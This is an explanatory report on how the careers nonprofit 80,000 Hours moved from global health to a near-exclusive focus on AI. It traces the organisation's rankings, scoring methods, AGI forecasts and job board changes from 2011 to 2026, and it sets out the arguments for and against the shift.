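# 80,000 Hours' shift from global health to AI: what changed, the reasons given and the objections

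## What 80,000 Hours is and how its advice changed from 2011 to 2026

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit in London that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011. The name comes from working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years, according to a University of Virginia account of the movement the founders came from. Most readers find the organisation through its website, which has a general career guide, profiles of the world problems that its staff think most need extra people, and reviews of specific careers. 80,000 Hours has also produced a podcast since 2017. Its advisers talk to selected applicants one to one, and its job board lists vacancies at other organisations that meet a threshold for expected impact.

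Members of the founders' movement, effective altruism, try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. This report also uses several AI terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions differ, so any forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on which one the forecaster uses. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including technical research on controlling them. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Much of the concern behind both fields is about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's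 future potential.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it didn't decide to put nearly all its new work into AI until 2025. Someone can agree with the ranking and still object to the 2025 decision.

### Bankers, bed-nets and a longer list of causes, 2011 to 2015

The interest in global health predates the organisation. In his 2026 retrospective, *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls seeing data from the philosopher Toby Ord that compared health treatments by how much ill health each dollar prevented. The best treatments, including childhood vaccination, were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Correcting errors in the original analysis lowered the top result, but the best treatments stayed well ahead. Many of the early staff began giving at least a tenth of their income to global health charities.

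Giving was at the centre of the first career advice too. The team began in July 2011 as High Impact Careers, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and by November it had its present name and a press campaign about bankers. MacAskill, who then used the surname Crouch, set out the argument in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford. He argued that a banker could earn well over £6 million, give away half and so pay for several charity workers. Someone else would have filled the charity job anyway, whereas the donations would not otherwise have happened. A donor can also send money to the best causes, while a charity worker has far less choice about where to work. More than 40 people had joined by then, and MacAskill expected each of them to save over 10,000 lives over a career. In its press release, 80,000 Hours called this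 approach "professional philanthropy"; it is now usually called earning to give.

For these first members, global health was more a cause to give money to than a field to work in. Besides banking, MacAskill's post recommended influential careers and research into neglected subjects, and after the campaign the staff complained that many people had misunderstood their message. The complaint appears on an early page of the blog, under the heading of its newest post, *5 ways to be misled by salary rankings*. The same page includes an interview about existential risk research with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, alongside pieces on health versus education, tropical diseases and the odds of becoming prime minister. The posts are undated but in order, and the interview falls close to the banker campaign. 80,000 Hours' later archive of posts on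 existential risk goes back only to November 2013, so anyone relying on it would date the organisation's interest in the subject too late.

By January 2014, global health ranked sixth of the eleven causes in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014), one place behind factory farming. The article gave each cause rough scores of up to 5 for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Global health had the highest tractability score, a 5, but only a 2 for importance. Research into which causes matter most came first, promoting effective altruism second, and global catastrophic risks third. The third category included pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids, as well as AGI, which the article introduced as part of "an unusual view we take seriously".

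The staff called the scores informed guesses and gave alternative rankings for readers with other assumptions. Global health might come first for readers who put more weight on common sense, or third for those who gave future generations less consideration. The staff also argued that malaria nets were a good use of donations because distributing more of them takes little extra skilled labour, but they were much less sure that nets were the best use of a reader's career.

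*The four big challenges*, an 80,000 Hours page from about 2015, gives a different order again. It opens with ending extreme poverty, followed by factory farming, catastrophic risks and research on priorities. However, the staff were describing the causes with the most support in their community rather than ranking them, and they already singled out AI as an especially dangerous and neglected catastrophic risk. Todd describes a progression from global health to animals, then to future generations, pandemics and AI. This fits the early documents reasonably well as an account of emphasis, but the stages overlapped a good deal more than a progression suggests.

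### AI in first place, 2016 to 2024

In 2016 the staff wrote nine new problem profiles and, with a sister project, published a numerical method for comparing problems, as 80,000 Hours (2016) reported in its annual review. Of the ten areas the staff thought most promising, AI ranked first and health in poor countries last, with more than a thousandfold difference between their scores, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Only AI, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities were "recommended"; the other seven, including health in poor countries, were "sometimes recommended". AI has ranked first ever since, although the staff later stopped using numerical scores, as they explained in reply to a forum post, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*.

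The career advice began to change in 2015, a year before the ranking, when the staff concluded that AI safety was short of technical researchers and published a career review of the work. By the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours counted 46 people with a relevant technical background who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of its advice. It had also found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. At about the same time, direct work in research, advocacy and policy replaced earning to give as the main focus of its advice.

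The resulting career changes still varied. Of the 32 from 2015 and 2016 that the staff rated most valuable, 16 led to jobs in effective altruism organisations, five to earning to give, four to AI safety or machine learning, and one to a start-up serving the global poor. In 2016 the staff also credited themselves with 115 new pledges to give a tenth of income through Giving What We Can. They expected the group's recommended charities to receive about £5 million as a result.

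In 2017 the organisation shifted its focus from introductions for newcomers to helping committed readers enter what it called priority paths. 80,000 Hours reported that its count of top-rated career changes rose from 19 to 50 that year, with technical AI safety and other AI roles the most common destinations. Its one-to-one advice later focused on the same paths. In a description of its services for forum readers, 80,000 Hours said that almost everyone its advisers spoke to would have at least a one in twenty chance of succeeding in a priority path or one close to it, and that people with other interests would get very little coverage. A graduate set on a career in global health could still use the website but was unlikely to get one-to-one advice.

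80,000 Hours added policy and security work to its AI advice after technical research. It first published a guide to working on US AI policy in January 2019. According to another of its archives, it added career reviews of information security in December 2022, AI governance in June 2023 and AI hardware in September 2023. In that archive, which runs to April 2024, the staff listed AI safety research and long-term AI policy under "top-recommended careers" but information security and AI hardware under "sometimes-recommended". By September 2026, the site menu above 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* included all four among its AI-focused paths. Information security and AI hardware therefore seem to have risen in rank between those dates, unless the archive's labels were already out of date in 2024.

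80,000 Hours also moved problems other than AI up its list. It published its profile of great power conflict in June 2023, and before 2025 it raised both that problem and factory farming. It had previously listed factory farming with global health under "other pressing problems", but it did not raise global health.

### What the 2025 announcement changed

80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum in March 2025 that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. In April it published a lightly edited version on its own website as *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AI was already at the top of the ranking, so the announcement was about how staff would spend their time.

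The largest cut was to new research. The staff would do little or no research on careers outside AI, and told readers to assume they would publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. They would also do less to build the effective altruism community. Instead, they planned to produce more writing and video about AI, do more headhunting for AI roles and reach out more actively to people who might fill them.

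Much stayed the same. Old articles and podcast episodes would remain online, though the staff might feature the non-AI articles less prominently. The job board would still list jobs outside AI but hold them to a higher standard. The general career guide would still come out as a book, since the text was nearly ready and a publisher had signed it. The staff did not advise every reader to focus on AI. They suggested two other careers services, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, to people with different priorities, and invited others to found new ones.

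The new focus still left room for some work outside AI. 80,000 Hours said staff would choose projects by how much they helped AI go better, not by how closely they were related to AI. Some biosecurity work still qualified, because AI may make biological weapons easier to build. Staff would use their judgement in other cases, such as updates on "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules. The podcast had to change more than the advising programme, because it had covered many subjects, while advisers had favoured people interested in AI for some time.

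The staff said the shift was not very big at the broadest level, since they were still helping people to have an impact through their careers, but big enough that they wanted "real change" in priorities and culture. They promised to revisit their goals after 2025 and set a fairly high threshold for abandoning the new direction. In the website version, 80,000 Hours wrote of AGI "by 2030" until January 2026. It now writes "within the next decade" and records the change in a footnote.

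### The June 2025 list and the July 2026 job board

Two months after the website announcement, the staff revised the problem list to match and explained the changes in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. They added an entry near the top for AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group or an authoritarian leader uses advanced AI to seize and keep extraordinary power. Until then, their AI profile had mainly covered systems that develop goals at odds with human interests. They also gave more space to speculative problems AI might create, such as the moral status of digital minds, and merged nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict.

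80,000 Hours also removed the "meta" problems, which are ways of getting better at solving other problems, such as building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and researching global priorities. Two of these had topped the list in January 2014. 80,000 Hours kept the articles online and still considered the work important, but no longer ranked it against problems like pandemics. Global health was still listed, towards the bottom of a single ranking, and 80,000 Hours noted that even the lower entries were far more pressing than what most people work on.

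The job board had stayed broader than the other programmes until July 2026, when its manager announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would keep entry-level and junior jobs in those fields, and slightly widen the criteria for them. Jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security, effective altruism and "macrostrategy", the study of the largest questions about humanity's direction, were unaffected. For the jobs it dropped, the board would link more prominently to Animal Advocacy Careers, Probably Good and the EA Opportunity Board.

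Global health is still on 80,000 Hours' problem list. In March 2026 the organisation ranked it below the main AI problems, pandemics, great power war, factory farming and wild animal suffering, and above climate change. In the shorter list of September 2026 it is sixth of seven "core problems". It was sixth of eleven in January 2014, so its numerical rank has hardly changed in twelve years, but it is now much less prominent in the organisation's work. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI's transformative effects. None of the 17 career paths in its September list is specific to the field, although a reader could work on global health through two of them, earning to give and founding new organisations.

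Documents like these reliably show the order of events and, mostly, their dates. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first six years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it did not follow the public into AI. The documents are poor evidence of motive, because an organisation's public pages contain only the reasons its staff chose to publish.

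## The argument for ranking AI above global health

The fullest statement of the case is a chapter of Todd's 2026 book on careers, also online as 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. Todd helped to make the change and wants readers to follow it, so the chapter is advocacy as well as history. It also relies on evidence that did not exist when 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, such as a 2023 survey of AI researchers and 2025 experiments on chatbots, so it is a better guide to how the organisation defends the ranking today than to what persuaded its staff ten years ago.

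### From global health to AI

Todd starts by comparing work on social problems in a rich country with work on health in poor ones. The world's poorest 800 million people live on about $1,000 a year, and Todd reckons that someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times wealthier. An extra dollar does more for people who have less, so resources should go about 20 times as far among the poorest. Todd estimates that choosing the best health programmes multiplies this by another five, for a total of 100. The estimate of five is deliberately cautious. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that the best deworming programme did about 13 times as much good per dollar as giving poor people cash.

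The hundredfold figure compares a typical programme in a rich country with one of the best in a poor country. Todd says in a footnote that comparing the best programmes in each would give a ratio closer to 20.

Todd then asks whether anything causes more suffering than poverty, and turns to factory farming. He writes that about a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, although the range in his footnote, 400 billion to 3 trillion, covers vertebrates that people kill for any reason. Philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on this, under 1% of what US donors give to international development. Some of that money has achieved a lot, with one campaign sparing around a billion hens from cages for about $85 million over ten years. Todd accepts that weighing animal suffering against human suffering is philosophically controversial.

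The argument about future generations starts with the example of leaving broken glass in a forest. This is wrong if a child later steps on it, and most people would say the same if the child came a hundred years later. If humanity lasted another 100 million years, with one generation per century, there would be a million future generations. None of them can vote or buy anything today, so politics and markets neglect them. Longtermism is the view that helping these generations should be a key moral priority now.

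Letting everyone die would be the surest way to fail future generations. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. This is why Todd ranks engineered pandemics above climate change, which he expects to be hugely destructive without ending civilisation. Philanthropists also spend $6 billion to $10 billion a year on climate change, compared with about $1 billion on pandemics.

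AI comes last in the chain. Todd argues that systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, after which people might lose control of them, or a small group might use them to seize power. About 1,000 people work on keeping such systems under control and making them act as intended. Todd thinks work on this risk is "plausibly another 100 times more impactful again", given its scale and the fact that it attracts under 1% as much investment as global health.

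The two factors of 100 have very different bases. The one for global health comes from incomes and charity evaluations. For AI, Todd starts with the gap in funding, which would by itself give a factor of 100 if the two problems were equally large and each doubling of resources achieved about the same amount. He then adjusts upwards because the risk is existential and downwards because AI is harder to make progress on. He settles on 100 after weighing these considerations, but says it is difficult to judge how they balance out.

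### How the scores worked

In 2016 the staff had tried to do this more formally. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the method, whose first version came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The method multiplies three factors:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
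- Solvability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they spend on it directly.
- Neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already has, and so on how large a proportional increase one more person or dollar represents.

Multiplying the factors gives the good that an extra person or dollar would do. The staff scored each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points meant a tenfold increase, so they could add the scores instead of multiplying.

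In 80,000 Hours' 2017 AI profile, for example, Robert Wiblin estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century, and gave the problem 15 points out of 16 for scale. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on annual funding of about $10 million, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, based on an estimate that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk. The total was 27.

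For health in poor countries, Effective Altruism Concepts gives only the overall gap of more than a thousandfold, or over six points, but the inputs in 80,000 Hours' *Global health* profile allow a rough reconstruction of the individual scores. Easily preventable diseases take away between 200 million and 500 million years of healthy life annually, which scores about 13 for scale. Spending is about $300 billion a year, which is above the range the neglectedness scale covers, so neglectedness scores zero. 80,000 Hours calls the problem "highly tractable" but gives no figure. If doubling the effort solved between 10% and 100% of it, solvability would score 6 to 8.

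| Factor | AI, 2017 profile | Health in poor countries, reconstructed | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | about 13 | AI, by about 10 times |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 0 | AI, by about 10,000 times |
| Solvability | 4 | 6 to 8 | Health, by 10 to 100 times |
| Total | 27 | 19 to 21 | AI, by 1,000 to 10,000 times |

If neglectedness were left out, global health would be level with AI or ahead. The cruder table of January 2014 had a similar pattern. In it, 80,000 Hours gave global catastrophic risks 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. Global health scored lower on everything except tractability.

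The staff expected the real differences to be smaller than such large gaps implied, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. They thought a gap of four points or more justified reasonable confidence, while three or fewer was a close call. By that rule, AI's lead over health was large enough for reasonable confidence, provided the inputs were roughly right.

The weakest input was the 10% chance of catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, the Harvard student Rachel Sadoff objected that the figure had no citation or explanation, and that money spent on a speculative disaster was money withheld from people dying of tuberculosis. She was right about the figure. Wiblin had interviewed several specialists and cited a survey, answered by 29 of 100 leading computer scientists, about when advanced AI might arrive, but the risk estimate was a judgement.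 In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, praised 80,000 Hours' table but judged the risks differently, ranking nuclear war first among existential risks, biotechnology second and AI third.

### From scores to judgement

Arden Koehler, then 80,000 Hours' website director, said the organization dropped the scores because the rough calculations had not been driving the staff's views and because the numbers looked more precise than they were. It kept the three factors, and its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* now presents them as simple questions.

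Under the newer method, Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, started from the previous list and decided how to combine everything without a vote or formula. She expected her own views to have an outsized influence, though she wanted a list the whole organisation could stand behind. 80,000 Hours had two research staff at the time.

Koehler's explanation weakens the 2016 scores as evidence. If the calculations did not determine the staff's views, the scores may largely have recorded conclusions they had reached in other ways. Evidence still matters under the newer method, since the staff publish their arguments and ask specialists to review major research. But they do not publish the surveys, so an outsider can't tell how much any particular finding changed the list. Starting from the previous list also gives old judgements a lasting advantage.

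80,000 Hours seeks advisers who share its values as well as advisers who know the subject, and Koehler said it had no formal way of weighing one against the other. She said the main obstacle was finding credible specialists willing to give their time, and that people with similar values tended to be keener to help. Relying partly on like-minded advisers is understandable for a small team, but it makes their agreement only weak confirmation of the moral premises.

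One commenter proposed a separate ranking for each goal, such as improving welfare over the next few decades or reducing the risk of extinction this century. This would show readers where the order depended on a value judgement. Koehler was unsure that another scoring exercise should be a priority and suspected it would still look too precise.

In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), 80,000 Hours' staff wrote of their list that "we're confident that we don't have it right". It is fair to call the ranking the considered judgement of a small group that has published its reasons, but too strong to say that it follows from the evidence.

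### Which premises the ranking needs

Todd's list is a good way to test how much the ranking depends on each premise. He puts loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics nearly level at the top. He still ranks global health below great power conflict and the problems involving animals.

A reader who doubts that AGI is coming would remove the two AI problems from the list, which would put pandemics first. A reader who also gives little weight to existential risk and future generations would move pandemics and great power conflict down, leaving factory farming first. Global health would come first only for a reader who sets aside animals as well. Todd suggests that people who don't expect rapid AI progress consider animals that are even more neglected, such as farmed fish and shrimp.

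AI might rank above global health even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Todd's calculation uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The world has about 8 billion people, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. If 10,000 people achieved that together, each would save 8,000 lives on average. Todd thinks this is perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save over a career by earning to give for global health.

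This argument depends almost entirely on the one-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Todd describes only as seeming plausible to him. If the 10,000 people lowered the risk by a twentieth of a point, AI work would only match earning to give.

Wiblin's older estimate, that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk, allows a rough check. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 takes a little over three doublings. If the total risk is 10%, the extra people would remove about a third of a percentage point, and AI work would still be six or seven times better than global health. If the total risk is 1%, they would remove only a thirtieth of a point, and global health would be somewhat better. On these figures, AI work is better if the risk is above about 1.5%. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of about 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so the case for AI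 does not depend on longtermism, though it does depend on a guess about solvability that nobody has been able to test.

Neel Nanda is among those who have taken this route. He was sceptical of longtermism when he sought 80,000 Hours' advice, and came to see AGI as a danger to people alive now. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally.

The calculation may still look like a bet on a tiny probability. Even on Todd's figures, each of the 10,000 people lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, so nearly all of them will make no difference to whether it happens. Someone distributing malaria nets can be fairly sure of preventing some deaths. 80,000 Hours' framework treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to certainly solving a tenth of it, and people who dislike long odds may reasonably reject this. The best reply is that the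 group as a whole has a one in a hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, and governments often spend money on chances like that. Each member's share is small only because the group is large.

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged another part of the argument, the enormous value of the future. As a commenter summarised his point to Koehler, the largest benefits come only if people reduce the risk now and keep it low for a very long time afterwards, which is probably more than anyone can do in a career.

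The value of removing extinction risk this century depends heavily on how much risk remains in later centuries. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it would survive nine more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add one century to that average. If the risk instead disappeared for good after this century and a million generations could follow, removing the same 10% risk would add 100,000 generations in expectation.

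Koehler replied that the staff had discussed Thorstad's arguments. She agreed that the value of reducing existential risk was probably not "astronomical" and that it could not replace every other consideration, but she thought it was still very valuable. The commenter answered that the criticism went further, because more plausible assumptions seriously weakened some of the estimates that put risk reduction first. Both can be right, because in the model preventing extinction still secures a century of human life, which is a great deal, but a gain of that size no longer outweighs every alternative. The comparison with global health therefore again depends on how large the risk is and how much people can reduce it.

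### Whether AI risk is still neglected

AI led the 2016 scores because of its neglectedness, which has changed more since then than any other factor. Wiblin put worldwide spending on AI safety at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017, with fewer than 100 people working on it directly. Todd cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 people and uses a deliberately high spending figure of $1 billion a year.

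On the old scale, $1 billion in spending would reduce AI's neglectedness score from 8 to 4. If the other scores stayed the same, AI's lead over health would shrink from 1,000–10,000 times to 10–100 times. Todd's "plausibly another 100 times" is at the top of that range. Counting people instead of dollars would reduce the neglectedness score only to 6. Todd would probably also raise the other scores, since he thinks the chance of an extremely bad outcome is higher than 5% and sees many more concrete research projects than there used to be. Even so, AI is much less neglected than when it first topped the list.

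Todd answers that 1,000 people are very few compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year spent on making AI more powerful, or the millions of people working on climate change or global health. Sadoff had already objected to the first comparison because spending in a parallel field is weak evidence of how much safety work is enough. The objection is fair, though faster AI development may well leave less time to find solutions.

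AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their products controllable, and Todd notes that some of their staff expect to solve the problem in the normal course of building the systems. 80,000 Hours' framework counts this indirect effort under solvability rather than neglectedness, on the principle that extra direct work achieves less where others are already making progress. The companies' work could therefore weaken the case for working on AI, even though counts of safety researchers don't include it.

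The assumption that each doubling of effort solves a steady share of a problem has another weakness. The forum post *against neglectedness* points out that some problems yield most of their value only at the end, as with eradicating a disease or inventing a vaccine. Controlling advanced AI may be one of them, if a partial solution fails when it matters. Joining a larger field could then be more valuable than joining a small one, because the larger field has a better chance of finishing. Todd expects progress to be more gradual, with many small safety improvements adding up to a large reduction in risk.

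There are also big differences within AI that the averages don't show. Todd estimates that only tens of people work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power, and a handful on how to treat digital minds. He suggests that the most pressing issues may now be obscure ones like these, as AI safety was in 2015. If so, the reasoning that first raised AI above global health would favour these newer problems over the parts of AI safety that have already attracted people and money.

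## The argument for working almost only on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years while still working on other problems. To justify dropping most of those problems, the staff had to show that an additional hour of their time would do more good on AI than on anything else, after allowing for what readers would lose. The ranking alone was not enough, because a general careers site might bring more people into AI work than a specialised one would.

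In the original forum announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) gave three reasons for working almost only on AI. AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. People could still influence how it arrived, but only until laws and norms settled. And 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people do so.

80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, so each article on another subject took the place of one on AI. Listing an extra job in another field took much less work, and the organisation kept its job board fairly broad in 2025.

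### The forecasts behind "AGI by 2030"

To support the 2030 date, 80,000 Hours cited the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where people post predictions. It also cited statements by people inside the leading AI companies, research by the group Epoch AI on what might limit the growth of AI systems, and a Convergence Analysis review of the arguments, whose author was about to join 80,000 Hours' staff. Epoch AI's research is mainly about whether companies can keep building bigger systems, so it leaves open what those systems will be able to do.

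A commenter called David objected strongly to the use of Metaculus. The Metaculus question's title mentions general AI, but a system could meet its conditions by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, or tests whether a system can learn new tasks as quickly as a human. David thought a system might pass all these tests and still be unable to replace most office workers.

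Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours' chief executive, agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI". He had included it mainly to show how much expectations had changed, and said the staff mostly used a definition of AGI from Google DeepMind. A footnote saying this was lost when they shortened the post for the forum.

Another member of staff, replying to a commenter who preferred a forecasting tournament from 2022, said that the Metaculus date had moved from between 2056 and 2058 in March 2022 to 2030 by March 2025. The staff member added that the Metaculus question had over 1,500 forecasters, while the tournament had about 30 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The newer forecast is probably better evidence for that reason, but having more forecasters does not help much if the question is about the wrong event.

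### Longer timelines, then faster progress

The Metaculus date then moved later. By January 2026 it was November 2033, about two and a half years later than at the start of 2025, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). AI companies had trained models on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. The skill mostly did not carry over to messier work like organising an event, although many people had hoped it would. Wiblin also attributed more than two-thirds of the gains from the new "reasoning" models to running them for longer on each problem, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips.

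At about the same time, 80,000 Hours dropped "by 2030" from its announcement. Its staff still thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, but they thought it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gave neither period a probability above 50%. Quite different forecasts fit this description. For example, the total chance of AGI by 2035 could be 30% (10% before 2030 and 20% from 2030 to 2035) or 80% (35% and 45%).

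The mood had changed again by July, when Conor Barnes, the job board's manager, wrote on the 80,000 Hours site that Claude Opus 4.5 and several later models had improved faster than expected. Barnes considered transformative AI quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040, and thought progress was very unlikely to level off. Barnes also thought a good outcome was relatively unlikely without much more work, given how little time was left, and called this an "all-hands-on-deck situation".

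Wiblin (2026) was more cautious in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded the same month. He accepted that progress had been remarkable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human professional would need. That length had doubled every four months since mid-2024, and the best models often completed tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. However, these were clearly specified tasks in the field where AI is strongest, and the professionals were new to the code. METR also requires models to succeed only half the time. At that level, Wiblin said, they fail about a third of the tasks however often they try.

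Wiblin also questioned the step from automating coding to automating AI research as a whole, since the messier parts of research could take many years longer. Models have improved since July, but the same question is still worth asking about any forecast that relies on coding. The improvement has largely answered David's point about long tasks, but less so his point about learning, on which Wiblin had seen no advance.

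The forecasts also refer to different events:

| Date | Forecast from | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The announcement | AGI, mostly as Google DeepMind defines it | Plausible by 2030 |
| March 2025 | Metaculus | A system that passes a set of tests | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus | The same | November 2033 |
| Early 2026 | The revised announcement | AGI | More likely in 2030–2035 than before 2030 |
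| July 2026 | The job board post | Transformative AI | Quite plausible within five years, quite likely by 2040 |

A system could pass the Metaculus tests without being transformative, so the last row is a bolder claim than its later date suggests. None of these estimates puts the chance of AGI before 2030 above 50%, and the case for focusing on AI does not require that. A one in five chance of AGI within a few years would make preparation urgent, if people can prepare usefully.

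That condition is harder for a careers adviser to meet than for most organisations, because careers take years to change. MacAskill pointed out in October 2025 that a typical member of a university effective altruism group is about 20 and needs roughly three years before contributing to AI safety, so new recruits would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. They would have very little time to help if AGI arrived by 2030. They would have much more if it arrived in 2035, but 80,000 Hours would then have had less need to drop its other work so quickly.

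The staff responded by favouring work that would produce results sooner. In 2023 they restarted the headhunting service they had paused in 2021, partly because they had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 491 searches and about 24 placements in which a search had made some difference. This is reasonable evidence that the organisation can help fill AI jobs, which was the third of its reasons. But the same contacts and experience might have been just as useful in other fields.

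### Why the job board went further in 2026

Listing jobs outside AI had little downside in 2025 and was unlikely to have much more a year later. The July 2026 decision therefore depended on which jobs the staff were willing to recommend. Barnes thought experienced people would do significantly more good in jobs related to transformative AI.

Barnes responded on the 80,000 Hours site to the objection that other work is much more tractable, saying that this was fair but not enough to outweigh the greater urgency and importance of AI. The post doesn't estimate the size of either advantage. In the scores from 2016 and 2017, health's advantage in solvability was between 10 and 100 times, so Barnes's argument depends a good deal on how much urgency has added to the case for AI since then.

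Barnes also argued that a person's fit for a job usually doesn't depend on the cause, because every field needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is true of many jobs, but it is least convincing for the ones the board dropped, since someone with fifteen years in malaria control has knowledge that an AI organisation may have little use for. Junior jobs stayed on the board because they build career capital, the skills and connections that let people do more good later. Some global health and animal charities, for example, expect staff to think carefully about probabilities, which is also useful in AI work. Barnes acknowledged that the board valued these jobs for a different reason than the charities did, since 80,000 Hours hoped the people who took them would later move to AI.

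Barnes accepted that, on some reasonable views, other jobs could do just as much good, and wrote that "we could be wrong". This uncertainty was also the reason for recommending other job boards more prominently.

### What the audience figures show

The podcast had to change the most. A member of the podcast team, replying to a listener under the announcement, said that about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 were about AI. The team now expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI over the next two years. Staff felt that the old proportion didn't match the urgency of the problem, but accepted that some listeners would lose interest and that the podcast would do less to motivate work on other problems.

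Job board users already seemed to prefer AI jobs. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that since the 2025 announcement, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. These users had come to a site that ranks AI first, and during that period the staff were highlighting AI jobs and spending less time looking for others. The figures suggest that few existing users would miss the jobs the board dropped, but they don't measure how many people would have used a board with more jobs in global health.

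80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey named it as important in getting them involved in the movement, more than named any other factor. Thirty-four percent named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. The survey missed anyone who visited the site and never joined the movement, and it predates the shift. But it shows that 80,000 Hours was a major way into the movement when its focus was broader, so critics were right to treat a change there as more than an internal matter.

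Engagement has grown quickly since. People spent about 446,000 hours with the organisation's content in 2022 and 579,000 in 2024. By September 2025, that year's total was already more than double 2024's. Most of the increase came from video, including a film about an AI scenario that drew 5.1 million views. 80,000 Hours had begun moving its podcast to video in late 2024, before the announcement, so the growth reflects a change of medium as well as subject. Staff suspected that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than other listeners.

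Other measures were less impressive. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' (2025) forum summary calculated that the organisation's costs had risen from about $15 to $18 per hour of engagement between 2022 and 2024. Website visits then fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* attributed mainly to a cut in marketing. None of these figures measures how many people changed careers because of the new focus, which would be the best evidence of whether it was working.

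### One cause or many

Some critics already worked on AI. One, who did so full-time and was mostly persuaded of longtermism, argued under the announcement that the best cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to one. The commenter also cited survey evidence that about 30% of people in the movement would not have joined without its focus on their top cause. Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that AI was the staff's best guess, not a certainty, and that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good.

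Others thought 80,000 Hours would be very hard to replace as a general adviser, because smaller projects could not quickly match its thirteen years of experience, strong position in search results and readers' trust. One commenter argued that the movement needs an organisation that gives advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate. Another replied that the movement also urgently needs a very good adviser on AI careers, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could become one fast enough. If both are right, the decision depends on which role another organisation could fill sooner.

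There are signs that other organisations can fill part of the general career-advice role. The EA Opportunity Board began adding full-time jobs in April 2026, with help from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles* (2026) reports that the share of visitors who clicked through to a job then rose from about 32% to 45%. But job listings are easier to reproduce than 80,000 Hours' reputation, and the people who most need general advice are those who have never heard of the smaller advisers.

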